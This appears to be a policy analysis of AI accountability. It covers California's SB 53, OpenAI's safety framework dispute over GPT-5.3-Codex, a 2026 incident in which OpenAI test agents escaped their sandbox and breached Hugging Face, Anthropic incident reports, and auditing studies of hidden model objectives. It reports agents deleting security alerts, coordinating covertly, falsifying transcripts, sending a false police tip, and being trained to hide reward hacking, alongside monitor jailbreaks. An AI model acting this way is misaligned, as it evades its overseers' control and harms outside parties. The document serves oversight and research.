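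Giving a regulator confidential access would also avoid some of the conflict with trade secrets. xAI says its most valuable secrets are its judgements about which data to use and how. Requiring developers to publish their reasons would expose those judgements more directly than requiring a list of sources does. A regulator could examine the judgements without revealing them to rivals, but the public would have to trust the regulator's conclusions.

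Orr's objection matters less to people who only need to know what the data contains. Thiel found abuse images in LAION-5B without knowing why anyone had included them, and the novelist can decide whether to sue once she knows that her book is in the data and where the copy came from.

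## Published safety frameworks and the complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for what it will do, whereas a training-data summary describes what it has already done. The rules cover which dangers the developer tests its models for and which precautions it takes when a model crosses a threshold. Without such rules, critics of a release can only argue that the company was careless, and the company can answer that it weighed the risks differently. Once the company has promised a specific safeguard for every model above a certain level, critics only need to show that a model reached that level without the safeguard.

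Since January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks a promise in its published safety framework can also break California law. Within weeks, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law this way when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

### What SB 53 requires

California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in September 2025. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would take about one-sixteenth of the operations in California's threshold.

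SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. It treats open-weight and closed models alike, because letting other people copy or modify a model counts as deploying it.

The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a biological or nuclear one, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

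SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing these risks and to comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets danger thresholds, chooses precautions, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from its own staff's use of its models. The law doesn't set the thresholds or specify which precautions are good enough.

| Duty | Who must do it | When | Who receives it |
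|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Review yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on a new model | All frontier developers, but only large ones must summarise their risk assessments | At or before release | The public |
| Summarise catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
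| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

A system card can serve as the report on a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

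Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer therefore doesn't have to report a model that escapes and damages only computers, unless the damage is catastrophic or the model also deceived the developer in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of them each year.

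SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a serious danger or a breach of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists.

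Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, compared with $2,500 under the law that California would probably use to enforce AB 2013. The penalty applies if they fail to publish a required document, fail to report an incident, make a materially misleading statement or fail to comply with their own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, though a watchdog group that finds a violation can complain.

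Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that California "trust but verify", but the enacted law relies mostly on trust. An earlier draft would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final version requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors and disclose how far those assessors were involved in testing a model, but it does not require an audit.

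### The promise and the release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two danger levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

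For such a model, OpenAI committed to strong security and to safeguards against misuse by customers. It also required "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. If it is also good at hacking, it could get around the monitoring and isolated test environments that OpenAI uses to control it, so it could be dangerous inside the company even if no customer ever used it.

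OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026. The company announced in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity. The model passed the threshold on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 attacks on simulated networks, while its predecessor completed eight. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model met the definition of High, but chose to be cautious because it could not rule this out.

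The card also describes OpenAI's protection against misalignment. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI acknowledged that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way adequate for a "Safeguards Report" on internal use, the document in which it must show that its precautions are sufficient.

The Midas Project therefore had nearly everything it needed for its complaint in two public documents. OpenAI's framework contained the rule, and the system card contained the High rating and an admission that the monitoring fell short. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the group accused OpenAI of deploying the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required.

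GPT-5.3-Codex is a closed model, and the complaint did not depend on access to its weights. With the weights, outsiders could have tested what the model could do unsupervised, though they could do much of that through OpenAI's ordinary service. They could not have learned from the weights what OpenAI had promised, how it had rated the model or how it was monitoring its own staff's use of it.

The rule applies to large-scale internal deployment, but neither document includes the number of employees using the model, which OpenAI did not disclose. The monitoring system covered "all internal Codex usage", which suggests that many were using it, and OpenAI's reply did not rely on the scale of use. OpenAI's staff would know the number, and under the framework they can also ask for a summary of test results and safety recommendations. An employee protected by SB 53 could therefore give the attorney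 general evidence that a watchdog cannot get.

### Whether the rule had a second condition

OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combines High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

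The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support. It lists risks in one column and safeguards in the next, and the risk column describes the danger of a model bypassing controls as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If the risk arises only when a model has both abilities, the safeguard might reasonably be required only then too. But the safeguard column, which contains the requirement, does not mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

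Another passage in the framework supports the critics. It lists arguments that OpenAI could use to show that its protection against a misaligned model is sufficient, including that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that a lack of autonomy is something to demonstrate in the Safeguards Report, not a reason to skip it.

The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. *Model Evaluation*, by the security company Irregular, supports OpenAI. In Irregular's tests, the model completed none of the complex attack scenarios and often failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. However, OpenAI wrote in its system card that the model had "improved long-horizon autonomy", and CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw it still producing new findings after tens of hours. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks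 for completing tasks autonomously.

In one simulated attack, the model set off security alerts, then used a key it found in a log file to get into the alert system and delete the alerts. OpenAI had told it to attack the network, so this isn't evidence that it would do the same unprompted. But it is still uncomfortably close to the danger the framework describes, a model that gets around the systems monitoring it.

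OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. When it couldn't rule out High hacking ability, it assumed that the model had it. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy either, but there it assumed that the model lacked the ability, relying on its experts' judgement and on substitutes such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. The framework doesn't clearly forbid this, but the cautious assumption would have triggered the rule. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, found little covert deception but much greater skill at sabotage than in earlier models. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on what a model is unable to do, as OpenAI's argument about autonomy does.

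The critics' reading of the text seems stronger, though a court could accept OpenAI's. Under SB 53, good faith could excuse a misleading statement by OpenAI if the statement was also reasonable in the circumstances, but the law has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its own framework.

### What the attorney general did

In February 2026, the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project could not force the office to reach a decision, and no one outside the government could require OpenAI to say more than it had told the press.

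On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, mainly over its agents' July break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. Neither Xinhua's article nor Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

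There is no public sign that the February complaint led to a penalty or a ruling. Unlike a watchdog, an attorney general can subpoena a company for information and complain in court if the response is inadequate. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30, and now alleges in its suit that the company answered largely with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages.

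The break-in doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its framework in February, because it involved different, experimental models in a test. But models in that test bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet, so the risk behind the disputed rule was real.

### Google's late system card

Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 in 2025 was in one way a simpler case, because anyone could see that the model was available without the promised card. Nobody had to interpret an ambiguous table or judge how autonomous the model was.

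But the promise was voluntary, so the British lawmakers who criticised the delay had nothing to enforce. In Bovens's terms, they could question Google and pass judgement on it, but the only consequence Google faced was bad publicity. It is unclear whether the pressure made Google act sooner.

Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a frontier model without the required report risks a penalty of up to $1 million. The rule leaves some room for dispute about early previews, because giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company might describe a public preview that way, but that description would be hard to defend if millions of people were using the preview for ordinary work.

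It could now cost Google less to publish a report on time than to defend a late one. But a penalty for lateness doesn't improve the report's quality. The statute requires only summaries of the risk assessments and their results, so a short model card could satisfy it.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

California's SB 53 holds companies to their own safety plans, so it is only as strict as those plans. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Fortune that the law sets a very low floor because a company need only adopt whatever safety plan it likes, describe it honestly and not violate it. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers "severe harm", defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe is much lower, at more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI wrote its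 definition five months before the state enacted the law.

Companies can also loosen their rules. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion, such as the use of AI to manipulate voters, and left that to its other policies. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of "Research Categories", which have less developed rules. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had downgraded important risks, and warned that the company's published list of changes was incomplete.

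OpenAI moved long-range autonomy to the same list. It had been part of Model Autonomy, a fully tracked category, but OpenAI decided that the risk was not yet understood well enough for full tracking. Ten months later, OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the model's lack of long-range autonomy, for which the company no longer had a formal threshold. The move may have been an honest judgement about the state of the science, but it left outsiders with no fixed standard for checking the defence.

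The same rewrite added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if another company releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that such a release has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit OpenAI, but it decides for itself whether it has met them.

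SB 53 makes it easier to see when a large developer loosens its safety framework, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. The developer must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification, so critics no longer have to compare versions line by line. A model could still come out before the change is published. OpenAI has promised to state the autonomy condition more explicitly in future versions of its framework. If it does, a complaint like The Midas Project's would be much harder to bring against a later model.

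Vague rules can protect a developer even if it never changes them. OpenAI's central standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this as "super vague" because the standard would be the right goal for any dangerous ability and does not specify how much protection is enough.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card illustrates the problem. OpenAI hired testers to attack an automated monitor that blocks dangerous requests, and in 1,375 hours they found six universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests. The UK AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours. That jailbreak succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden hacking requests when given up to 200 attempts per request. OpenAI still concluded that it had sufficiently minimised the risk, because such jailbreaks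 are hard to find and it also watches for suspicious accounts. A reader may find this reasoning unconvincing but could not show that OpenAI broke a rule.

The Midas Project avoided that difficulty by arguing that a required set of safeguards was absent, rather than that OpenAI's misalignment safeguards were too weak. Outsiders can check a promise to complete a specific step before a specific event much more easily than a promise to make something safe enough. A legislature that wanted usable complaints could require more promises of the first kind.

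Enforcing promises may also teach companies to make fewer of them. The Midas Project's complaint concerned a rule that OpenAI had added voluntarily. The LessWrong post, though otherwise critical, had welcomed the new framework's attention to misalignment during internal use. A rival that had promised nothing specific about internal use could have released the same model with the same monitoring without giving The Midas Project grounds for a complaint. OpenAI's lawyers will presumably take this into account when someone next proposes a precise commitment.

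SB 53 offers only partial protection against such a retreat. Every large developer's framework must cover internal use, but it can do so in a few general sentences. Audits like those in the earlier draft wouldn't have helped much, since the auditors would have checked each company against its own protocol. Duties set in the statute itself are harder for a developer to weaken. It can't, for example, extend the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident by editing its framework.

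Published frameworks still have value. OpenAI's framework led outsiders to learn that the company was using a model it rated as dangerous while its internal monitoring fell short of its own standard for a Safeguards Report. It also led OpenAI to explain publicly how it understood its rule. A framework with weaker promises would have produced less of both, which is a reason for the state to set minimum promises.

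### How companies use AI to build AI

Frameworks and system cards mostly cover what a finished model can do. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers also be required to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports that the proposal would give the federal government a closer look at this use, and that it comes as a federal task force is shaping the government's relationship with developers.

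Nobody could get this information from a released model, because the weights are the same whether people or AI agents wrote the training code, chose the experiments and checked the results. Even the complete training data and code would not reliably show who wrote each line or whether a person reviewed it.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in self-improvement if, for example, it lets OpenAI make a major advance in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether a model has reached this level unless they know how fast OpenAI's research is going and how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

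The GPT-5.3-Codex card reports only tests of ability in this area. In one, the model had to diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, and it did slightly worse than its predecessor. OpenAI used such results to rule out the High level, but they don't measure how much of OpenAI's research the model was doing.

SB 53 already requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. These summaries might cover AI-run research, but they are confidential, and a company that sees no catastrophic risk in the practice has little reason to describe it. A direct duty to disclose would apply regardless of the company's view of the danger. It would face the same trade-secret objection that xAI raised against AB 2013, probably with more force, because how a laboratory automates its research may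 be among its most valuable secrets.

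## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: incident disclosure by a closed developer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the attack, so outsiders could not download or prompt it. They had to rely on what Hugging Face and OpenAI told them, on three researchers to whom OpenAI gave access, and on officials who could demand records.

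### Who knew, and when

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 and the accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to similar activity in a hacking test; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
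| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intruder affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
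| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it found out, and told the public the next day.

OpenAI had been much slower to act on earlier signs. By its own account, the responders on June 27 saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the next incident did not know about the board or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but it postponed its review of how it handles such warnings, so the report doesn't explain why the information did not reach those leaders.

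California, which sued OpenAI in November, gives a different account of the discovery. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In OpenAI's published account, its own alert came first, and its staff then found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files. The difference matters for judging whether OpenAI's monitoring worked at all, but in both accounts OpenAI didn't notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

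### What OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI (2026) titled its first post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The headline does not mention that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, though the post says so further down. The post describes the findings as preliminary and credits OpenAI's security team with discovering the unusual activity internally, but it mentions none of the warnings from May, June or early July.

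OpenAI added details over the following week. It now described the "pre-release model" from its first post as a research prototype that it had never meant to release. It also said that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. Fortune (2026) reports that this update was seven bullet points long and came out alongside a 23-page report from Hugging Face. The number of models involved was uncertain at first. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report that there were three, whereas OpenAI's August report attributes the Hugging Face intrusion to two.

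The August publications were much franker. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and disclosed the missed signals. It also acknowledged that it had not been running its systems for monitoring agents' written reasoning on these hacking tests. It did monitor most staff use of coding agents, which it had discussed in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card.

OpenAI adds that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This claim deserves some caution because, during the investigation, OpenAI improved a monitor's ability to spot the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, and a monitor tuned on an incident will do well at detecting it. Outsiders can't repeat the test because they have neither the monitor nor the full records.

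### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also granted access to two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes that access and its limits in unusual detail.

They spent six days at OpenAI between July 29 and August 16. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' unedited reasoning. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth. The team could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or collect data directly from the company's systems.

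At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and provided a much larger set. To check this set, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A sample of 100 is large enough to be useful, because if missing agents had written 3% of the messages, there would be only about a 5% chance that the sample contained none of theirs. However, OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the team was checking one of the company's datasets against another.

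OpenAI had more control over the scope. It set the period as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the warning in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own network. The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six were about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the hacking test had contributed. None was about what OpenAI's staff knew or decided. The agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

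OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the team could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not flag, and they wrote that it had not. The flagged removals include some context about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI also limited the team to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100.

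Even within these limits, the team added to OpenAI's account. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them, because many already had the answers and feared that the scorer would reject the way they had obtained them. Better protection of the answers alone would not have removed that motive. In July, OpenAI had instead described models "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test, but its August summary is partly consistent with the team's finding.

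The team also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications it found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Any investigation that relies on logs would face the same problem, even if a court obtained OpenAI's complete records.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made errors and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The researchers didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

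The investigators also acknowledge their dependence on OpenAI. They worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no specific reason to doubt them. But unlike a court, investigators who need developers to invite them have a reason to be tactful.

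### From OpenAI's reports to California's complaint

The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on August 24, after joining other states in a letter demanding transparency and accountability. The subpoena defines the intrusion partly as the events described in OpenAI's own blog post, including anything "relating to" them. The post thus gave the state a description of what to investigate, and the state could then ask for much more than the post contained.

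California used OpenAI's disclosures more extensively. Its suit of November 16 draws on facts that had become known in several ways.

| Allegation | How the underlying fact became known |
|---|---|
| OpenAI removed safeguards from the models it tested | OpenAI's post of July 21 |
| It missed signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI's report of August 26 |
| Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's report of August 26 |
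| About 700 agents took part in the attack | The METR and Redwood report |
| Internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | An OpenAI report in October |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's answers to the attorney general |

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) mentions the October report and adds that the state also cites a November research report, in which OpenAI found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

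OpenAI will find it difficult to deny facts it published. California will have a harder time proving its claims that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety and broke its internal policies. For those, California will probably need internal messages and testimony, which it can seek through discovery, as the authors did in their case against Meta.

According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it acknowledged to investigators (last row of the table). Some or all of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and the two counts may depend on what OpenAI considered a loss of control. But the public can't judge that without descriptions of the incidents, and the state says OpenAI refused to give detailed information even to investigators.

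OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also called OpenAI's response to the break-in "extensive and transparent". The description has some merit, since OpenAI published an embarrassing account of its own failures within about five weeks of its first post. California argues that OpenAI chose what to include.

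The state's most powerful remedy is probably a court order changing how OpenAI works. California has asked for one, and also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, though it could count differently, for example by counting misleading statements. An order to change OpenAI's testing would affect the company far more than a fine of that size.

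Four advocacy groups had already filed a wider suit in the same court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. It cites press reports of incidents involving an Australian government health database, a university's digital library and vote counts in Georgia. The groups have no subpoena power of their own, so the case depends on press coverage and company statements unless a judge lets them gather evidence. Private parties suing under this law must also show that they lost money or property.

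### Europe's research exemption

By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which cited Euronews. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The Commission may first have to show that the AI Act applies. The Next Web reported that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The exemption applies to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not to testing in real-world conditions.

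OpenAI could make a good case that the exemption covers its main research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because it never intended to sell that model. The case is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. The Commission could also argue that the test took place in real-world conditions once agents reached other companies' systems. OpenAI would answer that it had designed the test to be isolated. If that answer is enough, the Act might not cover a developer's most dangerous experiments until the developer decides to sell the result.

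The timing also helps OpenAI, because the Commission's power to fine providers began about three weeks after the break-in. The Commission may find it easier to act on how the companies test models now than on what happened in July.

### Anthropic's reports and the Philadelphia tip

Anthropic, another closed developer, began disclosing similar incidents on July 30. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, it discussed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. That finding does not extend to every Claude incident,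 because the four cases did not include a separate one that British government testers had reported.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. Some of those sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one of these actions, in July, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable". The tip apparently did little damage, but the police still had good reason to want to know that a machine had written it.

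The Philadelphia case illustrates the limits of self-reporting better than the break-in at Hugging Face does. Hugging Face's security team caught the intruder and announced the attack, which left OpenAI little room to delay once it knew that its agents were responsible. In Philadelphia, the police had no reason to suspect that one message marked as spam came from an AI company's test, and they might never have known if Anthropic had not found and reported it. Part of the delay came from slow detection, which a duty to report promptly would not fix unless it also required the developer to monitor for such incidents.

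Self-reporting also lets the developer describe an incident first. OpenAI presented an attack by its agents as a partnership, and Anthropic could decide that the effects of Claude's actions were minimal before the affected agencies had expressed a view. Both companies did, however, disclose a lot that no statute clearly required.

### What the weights would have added

If OpenAI had published the weights of its main research model, outsiders could have run it on the same hacking test, ExploitGym, whose paper and code are public. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A researcher could have given the model the unsolved tasks and measured how often it tried to cheat. Wijk and colleagues could not do this because OpenAI gave them no access to the model.

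The results would have depended heavily on the setup. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT service. An outsider who guessed wrongly about OpenAI's test setup could therefore have overestimated or underestimated the danger by a similar factor. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents at once on a shared network where they could find one another. Few outside laboratories could afford to reproduce that, and one that tried would be running a new experiment, which could not show what particular agents did on July 11.

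The weights would also have contained no record of staff decisions, such as the advice on June 27 to let the test continue. California can demand such records from a closed developer as well as an open one. Publishing the weights would have given anyone who wanted to attempt a similar break-in a model that had already helped with one.

Open models did help Hugging Face investigate what the intruder had done on its systems, however. According to OpenAI's first post, Hugging Face had already begun to contain the intrusion and, with its own open-source models, to reconstruct what had happened. But it still needed OpenAI's records to learn what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

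### Whether penalties discourage disclosure

California's complaint might teach other developers to publish less, since OpenAI's most candid reports supplied some of the state's best material. How strong that lesson is depends on whether an incident would come out anyway. Suppose that a developer expects a penalty *L* if it reports an incident. If it stays silent, there is a probability *p* that someone finds out, in which case it pays *L* plus an extra penalty *S* for hiding the incident. Reporting is cheaper when

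*S* > *L* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If discovery is 90% likely, an extra penalty of about a ninth of *L* is enough. If it is only 5% likely, as it might be for a stray message in a police inbox, the extra penalty must be at least 19 times *L*. Halving the original penalty for developers that report themselves would reduce that minimum to nine times *L*.

This leaves out reputation, which can favor either disclosure or concealment, and the numbers are only illustrations. But it suggests that a fine for concealment will do little by itself when discovery is unlikely. A law could also make discovery more likely, for example through inspections or protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated further, ideally by independent researchers. If an inspector could read those logs, a developer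 would find it harder to leave out 53 incidents.

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, as KQED points out, so OpenAI would not have been penalised under the law's reporting rule for staying silent. The state instead relies on consumer-protection and nuisance law, and argues in part that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that its tests were strictly controlled. A cautious company could respond by giving fewer assurances and publishing fewer incident reports. A duty to report every unauthorised entry into someone else's system would remove the choice of whether to report such incidents, though the developer would still write the description.

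So far, there is little sign that the threat of penalties has stopped developers from publishing. Anthropic published its October report after California had announced its investigation of OpenAI. OpenAI published the reports on disabled monitoring and harder supervision while it was under subpoena. Both reports then appeared in the complaint, so OpenAI's lawyers may review the next one more carefully.

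## Auditors given different access to the same model

The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in could read the agents' reasoning but could not run the main model. Researchers have tested how much such limits matter through auditing games, in which they hide a flaw in a model, give investigators different kinds of access, and check who finds it.

### Four teams and a concealed aim

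The most direct comparison comes from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a model a concealed aim, a form of reward hacking, in which a model chases a high score from whatever grades it instead of doing what its users want. They also trained it to hide this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. Access to the weights and training data led to success, while the team limited to an API, which only passes questions in and answers out, failed, as Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

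This result can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the comparison varied both at once. The data alone might have been enough. Sheshadri and colleagues say the experiment inspired them to plant behaviours by training models on documents describing those behaviours, which suggests that the original training data contained such documents. If so, a team could have found a description of the aim with a text search, without examining any weights. To separate the two effects, Marks and colleagues would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data.

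Four teams is also a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team. The game also included no models without a problem to find, so it did not test whether teams would raise false alarms, which matters because a real auditor doesn't know in advance whether there is anything to find.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

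AuditBench repeats the exercise on a much larger scale. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour with either example conversations or descriptive documents, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

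An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced the human teams, which let the researchers repeat each investigation 16 times. The agent could always chat with the audited model and usually had one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
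| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a separate automated auditor | 30.9% |
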